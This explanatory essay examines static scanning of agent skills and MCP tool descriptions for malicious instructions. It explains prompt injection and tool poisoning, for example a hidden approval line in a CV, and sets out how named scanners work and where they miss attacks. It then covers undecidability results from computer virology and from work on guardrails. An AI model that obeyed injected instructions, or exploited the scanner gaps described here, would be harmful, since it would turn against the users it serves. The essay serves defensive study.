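# The limits of static scanning for malicious intent in instructions to AI agents

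## What agents are told, and how those texts are scanned

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it read files, run commands, search the web or call other programs, working step by step until it finishes a user's task. Much of the text that steers an agent comes from people other than the user or the company that trained the model. This text includes descriptions of the tools the agent calls, packaged instructions it loads to gain new abilities, and web pages and documents it reads. Any of these can contain an instruction that works against the user.

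Static scanning is a defence in which a program judges a text or file by reading it, without running it or letting an agent act on it. The alternative, dynamic analysis, means running the file or letting an agent act on it in an isolated environment, and recording what happens.

### Tool descriptions and skills

Many agents discover and call outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The agent's software requests a list of tools from an MCP server, the program that offers them, and the server returns each tool's name, description and input specification. An example in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) has the name "get_weather", the description "Get current weather information for a location", and one required input, the location. The model uses these entries to decide which tool to call and when. The description is nearly all the information the model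 gets about a tool before using it, and it need not match the program behind it. The networking company Cisco warns in *Your Agent Trusts Things You Never Approved* that a clean description reveals virtually nothing about what the implementation does.

An agent skill is a folder of natural-language instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to gain an ability. The main file is usually SKILL.md. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* explains that a skill reaches the model in stages. At startup, the agent puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the text that comes before the user's first message. If a skill seems relevant to the task, the model reads all of SKILL.md, and it opens other files in the folder only as needed. It can also run a bundled script without reading the code, so a scanner has to cover more than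 the model will see.

*Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that skills run with the privileges of the user who installed them, and that community registries distribute them with minimal vetting. In February 2026, anyone with a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account could publish on ClawHub, a large skill marketplace, according to the security company Snyk (2026).

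### Why the model cannot be relied on to ignore bad instructions

Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that gets the agent to follow an outsider's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with the much older problem of SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, someone types SQL into a field on a web page, and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which make it impossible for the database engine to interpret what a visitor typed as a command.

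Language models have no such mechanism. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that prompts a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, then adds the CV. If a candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, the model receives that line and the recruiter's instruction in the same sequence. Developers can train models to give priority to the real instructions, mark outside text as data, or run detectors over it. David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way programmers can mitigate SQL injection.

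The argument doesn't measure how often any particular model follows an injection, and a well-trained model may ignore most of them. But nobody can count on the model to ignore the next one, so people want to check the text first. David C's wariness of detectors extends to these scanners, especially filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways.

The security firm Invariant Labs coined the term "tool poisoning" for prompt injection carried in a tool description. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) stresses that the model receives the full description, while users typically see a simplified version.

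A detector can treat any instruction to the model in a CV as suspect, because it is out of place there. Skills are harder to judge in this respect because they consist of instructions to the model, and the detector has to work out which ones do not belong. Tool descriptions fall somewhere between the two. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* lists a finding for descriptions that interfere with the agent's course of action, on the ground that tools should be available for the agent to use and should not give it instructions.

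### One skill on its way through a scanner

Three scanners have well-documented designs. Invariant Labs released MCP-Scan in April 2025 to check tool descriptions; it is now called Snyk Agent Scan and also covers skills. Cisco makes Skill Scanner, and NVIDIA makes SkillSpector. All three combine pattern-based scanning, which looks for listed words, expressions or code structures, with model-based scanning, which uses a trained classifier or a language model to judge the text.

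Take a harmless skill, invented here, called trip-weather. Its folder holds a Python script, forecast.py, and this SKILL.md:

```
---
name: trip-weather
description: Look up the forecast for a trip and suggest what to pack.
---
Ask the user for the city and the dates.
Run scripts/forecast.py with the name of the city.
Important: give temperatures in Celsius.
Then write a packing list of at most ten items.
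```

The script reads the user's weather service key from an environment variable (a setting the operating system holds for programs to read), sends the key and the city's name to the service, and prints the forecast.

The scanner first collects the files. Cisco's *Architecture* describes a loader that reads the header of SKILL.md, finds every file in the folder, sorts the files by type and unpacks any archives. For trip-weather, this yields one text file and one Python file. Snyk Agent Scan first searches the user's machine for the configuration files of known agents to find out which skills and MCP servers they use. Skills are already on the disk, but tool descriptions come from servers. If a server runs on the user's own machine, Agent Scan has to start it by executing whatever commands the configuration contains. Even a scanner that analyzes only text may therefore have to run an untrusted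 program to get that text. Agent Scan asks for consent before starting these servers, and Snyk recommends an isolated environment for untrusted ones.

The pattern rules come next. Cisco's are lists of expressions and rules written in YARA, a language for matching text or bytes in files. The May 2026 version of NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* had 64 patterns in 16 categories, including commands to ignore safety constraints, directives in invisible text, and package names that resemble popular ones. NVIDIA's later *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* gives the count as 68. The instructions in trip-weather contain little that these rules would match. If the third line were in a tool description, however, MCP-Scan would issue a warning, because Invariant Labs lists "important", along with "ignore" and "crucial", as a word commonly linked to malicious activity.

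The scanner treats the script differently. It parses the script into a syntax tree, a structured map of its statements, and searches the tree for dangerous operations such as executing a string as code. It also uses taint tracking, which marks a value from a sensitive source and follows it through the program to a sink, a point where the value leaves. In forecast.py, the source is the environment variable and the sink is the request to the weather service. NVIDIA lists this flow, credentials reaching a network output, as critical. A script that stole the key would show the same flow, and would differ only in the address that receives the key and in whether the user expected the key to go there.

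The optional language model is meant for questions like this. In Cisco's design, the model runs after the fixed rules and receives the skill, a list of its files and the most serious findings so far. NVIDIA has the model compare a skill's claims with what its code appears to do. According to its description, trip-weather provides a forecast, and sending a key to a weather service is an ordinary way to get one, so the model has good grounds to dismiss the finding. But the model is also reading a stranger's text, so David C's argument applies to it as much as to the agent. NVIDIA adds protections to the model's prompt to stop malicious skills from manipulating the analysis.

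The scanner then merges the findings. Cisco's scanner removes duplicates and applies a policy (strict, balanced or permissive) that can switch rules off or change the severity of a finding, so the same skill can pass in one company and fail in another. Cisco's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes two further filters. A second language model can review all the findings and discard likely false alarms, and a consensus mode can run the first model several times and keep only the findings that a majority of runs report. Repeated runs help remove findings that come up by chance, but not mistakes that the model makes every time.

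The last step is to turn the findings into a verdict. NVIDIA assigns 50 points to a critical finding, 25 to a high one, 10 to a medium one and 5 to a low one, and multiplies the total by 1.3 for executable scripts. A score of up to 20 means safe, 21 to 50 means caution, and anything higher means "do not install". Suppose the fixed rules report two findings for trip-weather, the critical credential flow and a medium one for sending data to an outside address. The score is (50 + 10) × 1.3 = 78, which means "do not install". If the language model dismisses the credential finding, the score falls to 10 × 1.3 = 13, which means safe. The verdict in this example therefore depends on one judgement about purpose. The points are chosen weights, so a score of 78 does not mean a 78% chance of malice. In the instructions for *Skill Inspector*, a skill for reviewing other skills, NVIDIA advises against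 relying on the number alone, because a skill with a low score can still be risky and the behaviour behind a high score can be justified.

Scanner makers are fairly open about what they leave out. Cisco's *Skill Scanner* comes with the notice "No findings ≠ no risk". Its API marks a skill as safe when the scan produces no high or critical findings, which is a much weaker claim than "safe" suggests.

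| Scanner | What it inspects | What its makers exclude or disclaim |
|---|---|---|
| Snyk Agent Scan | Tool descriptions, prompts and resources of MCP servers; skills | Storing or logging the contents and results of tool calls |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | All files in a skill, with separate checks for Python code, shell commands and, optionally, binary files | Complete coverage, above all of novel attacks; any certification that a skill is secure |
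| NVIDIA SkillSpector | All files in a skill, its declared permissions, and known flaws in the packages it depends on | Behaviour at run time; text in images; compiled or encrypted code. May miss patterns in languages other than English |

### Three questions in one verdict

A verdict of "do not install" can mean that the text contains a risky instruction, that an agent following it would do harm, or that the author meant harm.

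A scanner has the best chance with the first, because the evidence is in the text. Even so, harmless texts that resemble an attack, called hard benign items, regularly cause false alarms. For example, a page of security documentation may quote an attack word for word without telling anyone to carry it out.

Whether harm would follow depends on what the agent is allowed to do and what other tools it has, neither of which is in the text. Invariant Labs gives the example of a data leak that needs three tools, each of which may be harmless alone: one that reads content from outsiders, one that reads private data and one that can send something out. Two of Snyk's published audits of individual skills are about this kind of exposure. Snyk's *gh-code-scanning* (2026) rates a skill as medium risk because it reads text on GitHub that outsiders can influence and then acts on it. Snyk's *security-scanner*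 (2026) fails a skill that searches code for exposed passwords and keys, rating it high risk because its example reports print the secrets in full. Neither audit alleges malicious intent by the skill's author.

The text of an instruction is only evidence of its author's intent. A careless author and a saboteur can write the same command to delete a folder. A malicious instruction may do no harm because every current agent refuses to follow it. An agent can also be harmed when the skill it uses contains no malice. Snyk writes that "the skill author did nothing wrong" when a well-made skill fetches a web page where someone else has planted an injection.

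Yet the same company conflated the questions in the headline of its marketplace audit, which reported "1467 Malicious Payloads". The audit found 1,467 skills with at least one security flaw of any kind, including keys that developers left in by accident. Human reviewers confirmed 76 payloads as malicious. NVIDIA does something similar in its summary of a study of skills, where it puts "likely malicious intent", which answers the third question, under the label "high-severity", which answers the second.

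### Measuring a scanner's mistakes

Four figures describe how well a scanner sorts a collection of items. Suppose it reads 100 skills, of which 10 are malicious.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Benign | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Recall is the share of malicious items that the scanner flags, which in this table is 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags, 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious, 8 of 17, or about 47%. The base rate is the share of all scanned items that are malicious, 10%. The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of flagged items that are benign, which here is about 53%. The gap between the two widens as malicious items become rarer.

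The figures also depend on which of the three questions determined each skill's row. If "malicious" means that the author intended harm, trip-weather belongs in the benign row and a flag on it is a false positive. If it means that the skill contains a risky pattern, the same flag is a true positive, and the same scanner has higher precision. ramimac.me's *Claude Code Skills Scanner Benchmark*, a comparison of eight scanners, handles this by adding a third category, the "benign true positive", for a correctly detected pattern that turns out to have a legitimate purpose.

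## Proofs about programs: why no scanner can recognise every virus

A perfect scanner would have a recall of 100% and a false-positive rate of zero. Computer scientists have proved that no scanner can correctly judge every possible program, and this limit applies to scanners that check the scripts in a skill. Fred Cohen gave the first proof in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) and published it in a journal three years later. The proof covers only programs; whether it extends to instructions in ordinary language is a separate question.

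*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself, possibly a changed one. A virus does not have to cause damage. Cohen's example of a harmless virus asks for permission, compresses other programs to save disk space and attaches itself to each of them. The definition depends on what a program does when it runs, not on what its author intended.

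### A program that calls its own detector

Suppose someone has written a perfect detector, D. It reads the text of any program, always finishes, and returns "true" if the program is a virus and "false" if it is not. Cohen's argument is that anyone who has D can use it to write a program, P, that D misjudges. P works as follows:

1. Call D on the text of P.
2. If D returns "true", stop.
3. If D returns "false", infect another program.

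If D returns "true", P stops without infecting anything, so P is not a virus and D is wrong. If D returns "false", P infects another program, so P is a virus and D is wrong again. The argument doesn't depend on how D works, so it applies to every candidate detector. Virus detection is therefore undecidable, which means no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is a virus.

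Once D is fixed, P either always spreads or always stops, so P itself is not paradoxical. A different detector may well classify it correctly. D gets P wrong because P's author wrote P to do the opposite of what D predicts.

3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024), a blog post by Juan Tapiador, notes that the argument assumes D is static. A detector that ran P would never get past P's first step, because P would call the detector again. Cohen makes a separate argument about detection by behaviour. Under his definition, a compiler (a program that translates source code into a runnable program) counts as a virus when it compiles a new version of itself, which it does only on certain inputs. To know in advance which runs will infect something, a detector would have to recognise those inputs by their appearance, which is the problem Cohen had just shown to be undecidable.

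This second argument is about predicting what a program will do. Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017), sees no theoretical barrier to perfect software for watching a running program and blocking malicious actions, provided "malicious" can be defined precisely enough. Such a monitor can wait until the program tries to write to another program, whereas a static scanner has to predict beforehand whether that will ever happen.

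*Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, by Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, reports an objection to the proof. Franz Steinparz noticed in 1991 that it only excludes detectors that are not viruses themselves. Suppose D infects a file whenever it runs. P calls D in its first step, so P causes an infection whatever D returns. D can then return "true" and be right. A proof that no perfect detector exists has to exclude such a detector too, even though nobody would install it.

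Thimbleby, Anderson and Cairns (1998) raise the other objection in *A Framework for Modelling Trojans and Computer Virus Infection*. They point out that Cohen's proof never uses any fact about infection, because the infecting step is only a name and one could replace it with something as trivial as setting a variable to zero. In their view, Cohen has proved a standard result about telling programs apart and has not modelled viruses. That is a fair criticism of the proof as a theory of viruses, but it also means that the result applies to scanners for more than viruses, since the same construction works for any behaviour that a program can perform or not perform depending on what the detector returns.

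### The halting problem

Cohen published a more formal proof in 1989, which derives the result from the halting problem. The problem is to decide, from a program's text, whether the program will ever finish. Running it is not enough, because a program that is still going after a million steps may stop at the next one. Checking for a repeated state is not enough either, because a program with unlimited memory can run forever without repeating one. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm gives the right answer for every program. His argument, as Evans retells it, works like Cohen's first one, using a program that applies the supposed halting test to itself and then does the opposite of what the test predicts.

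Cohen's 1989 proof is a reduction: it shows that a perfect virus detector would solve the halting problem, so there cannot be one. Evans gives a short version of his own. Take any program A, and build a second program B that does two things in order:

1. Run A, but divert every change A makes to files into a temporary copy, and delete that copy afterwards.
2. Infect a file.

B reaches its second step and infects a file if A halts, but not if A runs forever. B is therefore a virus exactly when A halts, so a perfect detector could determine whether A halts just by reading B. (Evans's printed formula has a stray "not" that would reverse the answer, but the surrounding explanation states it correctly.) The diversion in step 1 handles the case where A is itself a virus that spreads and then never halts. Without it, the detector would correctly call B a virus, and the reduction would wrongly imply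 that A halts.

B never calls the detector, so it makes no difference whether the detector is a virus, and Steinparz's objection falls away.

Cohen's 1989 paper models a computer as a Turing machine, an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. It defines a virus as a sequence of symbols, belonging to a set, that makes the machine write another member of that set elsewhere on the tape. *Modeling Computer Viruses* (van Zelst, 2008), a master's thesis in logic, shows that this definition is so broad that, for some machines that do little more than lengthen their input, every sequence up to a certain length counts as a virus. Van Zelst concludes that Cohen's results have no bearing on computer viruses and that undecidability would have to be proved again from a more plausible definition.

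The criticism of the definition seems right, but it doesn't undermine the conclusion about detection, because Evans's reduction needs only the ordinary idea of a program that copies its code into another program. Thimbleby and colleagues also reject Turing machines as a model, arguing that a Turing machine has no "other" programs to infect. Detection is also undecidable in the framework they built instead.

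### Rice's theorem

The reduction works for many behaviours besides infection. If B's second step is changed to "delete the user's photographs" or "send the user's password to a stranger", the reduction shows that no algorithm can recognise every program that does those things. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published the general result, which covers any property that depends only on what a program does when it runs, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. *Computer Virus Infections*, a declassified article from the US National Security Agency, applies the theorem to the property of being infected, with the cautious wording that undecidability "would seem to follow".

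The script in the trip-weather skill is an easy case because it runs a few steps and stops. But suppose a script had a long calculation followed by a line that sends the user's key to a stranger. The script would steal the key only if the calculation ends, and no scanner can tell, for every possible calculation, whether it ends.

Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text. A pattern-based scanner can determine without error whether a script contains the word "password", or whether it has a line that opens a network connection. Errors arise when people use the pattern to judge behaviour, because a program can contain the line and never run it, or do the same thing with different code.

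The theorem also does not cover the author's intent, but for a different reason. Intent is not a property of the program, because a careless author and a saboteur can write identical text.

### One virus that every detector gets wrong

Cohen thought that his result did not rule out specialised detectors. He wrote that any particular virus can be detected by some scheme, although any particular scheme can be circumvented by some virus.

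David Chess and Steve White showed in *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000) that the first half is not strictly true. They treat a virus as a set of programs in which each member produces every other, directly or through several generations. This allows for polymorphic viruses, whose copies differ from one another. By their definition, an algorithm detects a virus if it finishes on every program and returns "true" for every member of the set and for nothing else.

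Their example is a virus called W. Every member of W contains a test that it applies to its own text. If the test returns "true", the program stops. Otherwise it makes a copy of itself with the test replaced by a randomly chosen program. In the simplest member the test always returns "false", so that member always spreads. Since the replacement can be any program, any algorithm C proposed as a detector for W is itself the test in some possible copy. If C returns "true" for that copy, the copy stops without producing anything, so it belongs to no virus. If C returns "false", the copy spreads and belongs to W. C is wrong in both cases, even if its author had a sample of W and understood it completely.

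Chess and White then relax the definition, since people may not mind if a detector for W also flags some other virus. The detector must still return "true" for members of W and must not return "true" for programs that belong to no virus, but it may return anything for members of other viruses. C fails even under this definition, because when it wrongly returns "true", it does so for a program that just stops, which is not a virus.

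The two results differ in the order of their quantifiers, the phrases "for every" and "there is":

| Result | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen | For every detector A, there is a virus V that A does not detect | ∀A ∃V: A does not detect V |
| Chess and White | There is a virus V that no detector A detects | ∃V ∀A: A does not detect V |

Cohen's result shows that no single program can perfectly detect every virus, but it leaves open the possibility that each virus has its own perfect detector. W rules out that possibility because no program can detect it perfectly.

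Here, "does not detect" means only that the detector errs on at least one program, and which program that is still depends on the detector. A detector that flagged everything built like W would catch every member of W, and its only errors would be false alarms about copies that happen to stop. Chess and White say no user would object to these false alarms, since such copies are so close to programs that do spread. They add that W is not a very viable virus, that their title is deliberately provocative, and that there is no reason to doubt that a program could detect such viruses well enough for all practical purposes. They do think their result dispels the belief that having a sample of a virus always makes it possible to write a detector free of false positives.

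### Other undecidable questions, and tools that answer them anyway

Selçuk and colleagues collect three further results from the study of malicious software, all of which reduce from the halting problem. Each concerns a question that an analyst would very much like a tool to answer:

- **Template matching:** does this program contain a given kind of malicious behaviour, such as mass mailing, however its author wrote it?
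- **Unpacking:** does this program carry another program hidden in its data, which it will unpack and run?
- **Trigger-based behaviour:** does this program do something different on a certain date, or when it receives a certain command?

Researchers still built a working tool for each question. Mihai Christodorescu and colleagues tested a template matcher on seven variants each of three email worms. It recognised all 14 variants of Netsky and Bagle, but missed Sober because the prototype could not match calls to a particular software library. It raised no false alarms on harmless programs, although it could not take apart 2.22% of them for analysis. The tool avoids the problem of undecidability by returning only "yes" or "don't know", so it never has to declare a program clean.

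Paul Royal and colleagues wrote PolyUnpack, which records the instructions visible in a program's file, then runs the program one instruction at a time and looks for any that are not in that record. It found hidden code in many samples that a popular signature-based tool had missed. MineSweeper, by David Brumley and colleagues, works out what conditions would send a program down each of its possible paths. It found the trigger in every real sample they tried, in 2 to 28 minutes, but it is not guaranteed to find every trigger.

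These are small tests by the tools' own makers, and a matcher that recognises 14 of 21 worms still needs work. But the tests show that an undecidability proof is a poor predictor of whether a tool will be useful. PolyUnpack and MineSweeper also run at least part of the programs they examine, so their success is weaker evidence of what a scanner can find by reading alone.

### What changes when programs are limited

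Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Evans points out that the halting problem is in theory solvable for any real machine. A computer with finite memory has a finite number of possible states, and if it runs for more steps than it has states, it must have repeated one and will never stop. This is no help in practice because there are too many states. A memory of 16 kilobytes holds 131,072 bits and so has 2^131,072 possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

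Stricter limits make the questions decidable, but often still hard. In *Reliable identification of bounded-length viruses is NP-complete* (2003), Spinellis considers a much easier task than Cohen's, in which the detector only has to recognise mutated copies of a known virus of limited length. He shows that even this task is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that finds solutions quickly in every case. A fast method for any one of these problems would give a fast method for all of them.

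The best-known NP-complete problem is satisfiability. It involves deciding whether a formula made of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not" has any setting of the variables that makes it true. Spinellis shows how a fast, reliable virus detector would solve this problem. For any such formula, he describes a virus in which each copy carries a rule for making the next copy, a counter that starts at 0, and a record that starts as "false". To make a new copy, the rule reads the counter as a binary number, uses its digits as settings for the variables, and evaluates the formula. If the formula is true, the record becomes "true" and stays that way. Either way, the counter then goes up by one.

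Spinellis's worked example is the formula "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀", which has two variables and so four possible settings:

| Counter | x₀ | x₁ | Formula | Record in the next copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | false | false |
| 1 | true | false | false | false |
| 2 | false | true | true | true |
| 3 | true | true | false | true |

After four generations the counter stands at 4 and the record is "true". The detector receives the original virus and a second program with the same rule, the counter at 4 and the record "true", and must decide whether the second is a mutation of the first. It is one if and only if some setting of the variables satisfies the formula. If no setting does, the record is still "false" when the counter reaches 4, so the second program is not a descendant. The detector cannot simply follow the generations, because each extra variable doubles their number,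 and 50 variables give more than a quadrillion. Reliably identifying mutations is therefore at least as hard as satisfiability.

Selçuk and colleagues list similar findings for other tasks. Jean-Marie Borello and Ludovic Mé proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether one program is a metamorphic variant of another, meaning a version with its whole code rewritten. Cohen had shown that, without limits, the related question of whether two versions of a virus are equivalent is undecidable. In his proof, each version calls the supposed test and acts on the result. Denis Bueno and colleagues found that the unpacking question becomes decidable when time or memory is limited, and that it is NP-complete when time is limited. These results all describe the worst case, so a method that is slow on the hardest inputs can still be quick on nearly all others.

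Spinellis describes a simple way to detect the virus in his proof, which is to flag every program with the same copying rule, whatever its counter and record. This detector would run in time proportional to the length of the program and would catch every real copy. Its false alarms would be programs identical to the virus except that they hold a combination of counter and record that the virus never reaches. He expects that users would find this good enough.

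He is more concerned about viruses that rewrite themselves so thoroughly that only short stretches of code stay the same, because short patterns also turn up by chance. He estimates that an 18-gigabyte disk full of music files probably contains any given sequence of four bytes. There are about 4.3 billion such sequences, so if the bytes were random, each would appear about four times on the disk. A scanner that relied on a four-byte pattern would raise false alarms constantly.

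### Unavoidable errors and their frequency

The proofs show that no detector can always give a verdict and always be right, but a scanner's maker can still choose which errors to accept. As Evans notes, a detector that flags nothing has no false positives, and one that flags everything misses no virus. A scanner can also return no verdict on difficult programs, as the template matcher does. Chess and White consider the main everyday use of Cohen's theorem to be dismissing, without further study, any claim to detect "all possible viruses known and unknown".

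The theorems prove that any given detector fails on some program, but not how often detectors fail. The programs constructed in the proofs are also peculiar. One contains a copy of the detector, and another runs an endless calculation before it does any harm. Chess and White observe that antivirus software gives false positives on an enormous number of programs that have never been on any user's computer, and that nobody worries about this. They describe acceptable detection as catching every viable copy of a virus, and preferably some minor variants, while flagging only a vanishingly small number of the innocent programs that people actually have.

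That standard depends on which programs exist in the world, so it is hard to formalise. Chess and White asked theorists to work on a formal version, and Spinellis raised the same question. As a partial substitute, Bergstra and Ponse's *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* replaces detection with a weaker notion, "risk assessment of security hazards", which is decidable for a large class of program behaviours.

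Attackers do not pick programs at random. An attacker who knows how a scanner works can search for a program it gets wrong, and Cohen's theorem guarantees that such a program exists. The theorem does not establish how much effort the search takes or whether the program would be useful to them. All of these theorems are consistent both with a scanner that fails only on logicians' constructions and with one that misses half of the malicious files in circulation, so telling such scanners apart requires measurement.

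## Proofs about language: what carries over to instructions for agents

Cohen's proof and Rice's theorem are about programs, but a SKILL.md file is mostly prose. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem to screening a language model's input and output text. It distinguishes syntactic rules, such as "contains no word from this list", from semantic rules, such as "gives no instructions for an illegal act".

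The argument starts from the fact that some texts describe programs. Suppose a semantic rule permits or forbids such a text according to what the program computes. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can apply the rule correctly to every program description, unless the rule permits all of them or none. An algorithm that applied the rule correctly to every text would also have to apply it correctly to these descriptions, so it cannot exist.

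This extends the result only slightly from programs to language, because the hard cases are still texts that contain a program. The argument does not apply to a plain sentence like "email the user's files to this address". Glukhov and colleagues also concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited inputs and memory. They prove a second theorem that holds for texts of limited length, but it concerns a model's outputs. They note that it gives no impossibility result for inputs, which are what scanners of skills and tool descriptions read.

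### Exact guards

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, work out which rules a checker can enforce perfectly and which it cannot. Their main result is about text that a model produces, and it uses these definitions:

- A generator is a program that produces a text from a prompt and a random seed. It is full if it can produce every finite string.
- A policy is a set of forbidden strings, B. All other strings are permitted.
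- A guard is a computable check that receives a prompt and an output and always returns "block" or "pass".
- A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted output, and exact if it does both.

Either half is easy to achieve alone, by blocking everything or by passing everything. Theorem 1 describes when one guard can be both, given a full generator:

- (a) An exact guard exists if and only if B is decidable (some algorithm sorts every string correctly).
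- (b) If B is undecidable, no guard gets by with a finite number of mistakes. A sound one wrongly stops an endless supply of harmless texts, and a permissive one lets through an endless supply of forbidden texts.

One direction of (a) is immediate, since an algorithm that decides B can serve as the guard. For the other direction, suppose we have an exact guard and want to know whether a string w is forbidden. The guard also needs a prompt, so we try every combination of prompt and seed in a fixed order until the generator produces w. The search always ends because the generator is full. We then give the guard that prompt and w, and its verdict is the answer. This works for every string, so B is decidable.

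For (b), suppose that a guard, used in this way, were wrong about only finitely many strings. A new check could then contain a list of those strings and reverse the guard's verdict on them. This check would be right about every string, so B would be decidable. The argument requires only that the list be finite, not that anyone know what is on it. If B is undecidable, the guard must therefore make infinitely many errors. A sound guard never passes a forbidden string, so all its errors are permitted strings that it blocks. A permissive guard's errors are all forbidden strings that it passes.

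The appendix adds two results relevant to building and certifying scanners. If B is undecidable, then for any guard that makes random choices, there is some output that it misjudges with probability at least one half. Taking the majority verdict from several runs, as Cisco's consensus mode does with its language model, can't be relied on to correct that error. If B is infinite, no algorithm can tell from a guard's code whether the guard is sound. People can still prove particular guards sound, the simplest being the one that blocks everything.

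Amer and colleagues say that several of their results are close to known ones. Kevin Hamlen and colleagues showed in 2006 that static analysis can enforce a property of programs if and only if the property is decidable.

### Which policies have an exact guard

A ban on listed phrasings is decidable. Amer and colleagues allow the list to be any regular language, roughly a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise in one pass from left to right. The check takes one step per character. It can also use a little context, for example to ban a word unless a certain other word comes right after it. A pattern-based scanner can therefore detect its own patterns exactly, but it cannot do the same for what people mean by "malicious".

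Whether a program violates a ban on harmful actions is undecidable, as the proofs about viruses suggest. Amer and colleagues point out that a machine could still, in principle, list all the harmful programs, because running one for long enough will reveal the harmful action. No machine can list all the safe programs, because one that has done nothing harmful so far may still do something harmful later. The question becomes decidable if every program is sure to stop within a number of steps that the guard can calculate from its text, because the guard can then run the program for that long.

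Corollary 2 concerns instructions to a recipient, which is anything that receives a message and then performs a sequence of actions. The policy forbids every message that leads the recipient to a harmful action. A recipient is "instructable" if an algorithm can translate any program into a message that makes the recipient perform exactly that program's actions.

No exact guard exists for messages to such a recipient. The proof adds one step to Evans's reduction. It takes the program that does harm exactly when another program halts and encodes it as a message. An exact guard for messages could then solve the halting problem.

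This recipient is an exact interpreter of programs with unlimited time and memory. The corollary covers a human reader only if instructions can be written in some form that the person would carry out in the same way. Amer and colleagues add that it "is not a theorem about persuasion."

### Watching actions

A guard checks a text in advance, while a monitor, in the same framework, checks each action a running program is about to perform and can stop the program before it acts. Theorem 2, the counterpart of Theorem 1, states that an exact monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden action sequences is decidable.

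When a policy bans a list of actions, a monitor can decide whether a program's next action is on the list and stop the program if it is. This prevents every banned action and never stops a program that isn't about to take one. However, no scanner can determine for every program, from its text alone, whether it will ever take a banned action. Evans made the same point informally about antivirus software.

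This works only if someone lists the harmful actions and the monitor observes every action and can stop any of them. In the trip-weather example, the policy could be that forecast.py may contact only the weather service. A monitor that controls all network connections could enforce this exactly without reading SKILL.md.

The advantage disappears if the violation is delivering a forbidden text. A program may do something as ordinary as writing a file, with all the harm in the file's contents. The monitor then has to judge those contents before handing them over, and Amer and colleagues prove that this is at least as hard as deciding whether a text complies with the policy. Another monitor watching the file's recipient can still stop the recipient from taking a banned action.

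Exactness here is relative to the listed action. A monitor that bans the deletion of files will also stop deletions that the user wanted.

### From outputs to submissions

Theorem 1 is about a model's outputs, whereas a skill scanner reads what strangers submit. The theorem carries over easily in one respect. An attacker can write any string, so the public takes the place of the full generator. The proof also becomes shorter, because a scanner that reads only the submission needs no prompt, which removes the step of searching for one. The impossibility result holds even if attackers can't submit every string, as long as they can submit the messages used in the reduction.

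Real submissions have length limits, though. Agent Skills' *Specification* allows 64 characters for a skill's name and 1,024 for its description, and Anthropic limits descriptions on Claude.ai to 200 characters. Anthropic only advises keeping SKILL.md under 500 lines, but a model can process only a limited amount of text at a time. With a maximum length, the number of possible texts is finite, so a guard could be a table with the correct verdict for each one. Every policy on these texts is therefore decidable, and Theorem 1 no longer rules out an exact guard.

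Nobody could write out that table, because even with just the 26 letters and a space, the number of possible 200-character descriptions has 287 digits. Amer and colleagues also prove that, for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can produce the right guard for every maximum length. They add that this does not show that the guard for a particular system is unavailable or would take a lot of resources. Limiting the length therefore removes the proof of impossibility without supplying a usable method, much as limiting memory does for the halting problem.

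### Whether an agent is an interpreter

The other condition, that the recipient carries out any encoded program exactly, is harder to meet. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey), Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) assume it is met. They write that agents with external memory and repeated tool use are Turing-complete, able to carry out any computation. They conclude that predicting whether an agent will take a specific sensitive action is "mathematically equivalent to the Halting Problem". For the premise they cite one paper, by Daniel Kang and colleagues, on how attackers can misuse language models.

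The first theorem concerns a hypothetical verifier that can tell, for any agent, whether it will always stay within its permissions. The proof uses an agent whose system prompt tells it to simulate a given machine and to perform a forbidden action if and only if the machine halts. This is the same reduction, and it is valid for an agent that follows its prompt without error for as long as the machine runs, which may be forever.

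Shi and colleagues then argue that an ideal filter for prompt injections is impossible too, because whether an input makes an agent deviate from its intended behaviour is a semantic property covered by Rice's theorem. This doesn't follow as it stands. Rice's theorem is about sorting programs, while a filter sorts the inputs to one particular agent. Sorting the inputs to a fixed program can be trivial, for example when the program ignores its input. The filter's task is undecidable if the agent can act as an interpreter for every program, but that assumption needs support. Amer and colleagues warn against taking it for granted: "an agent that reads documents is not thereby the instructable recipient" of their corollary.

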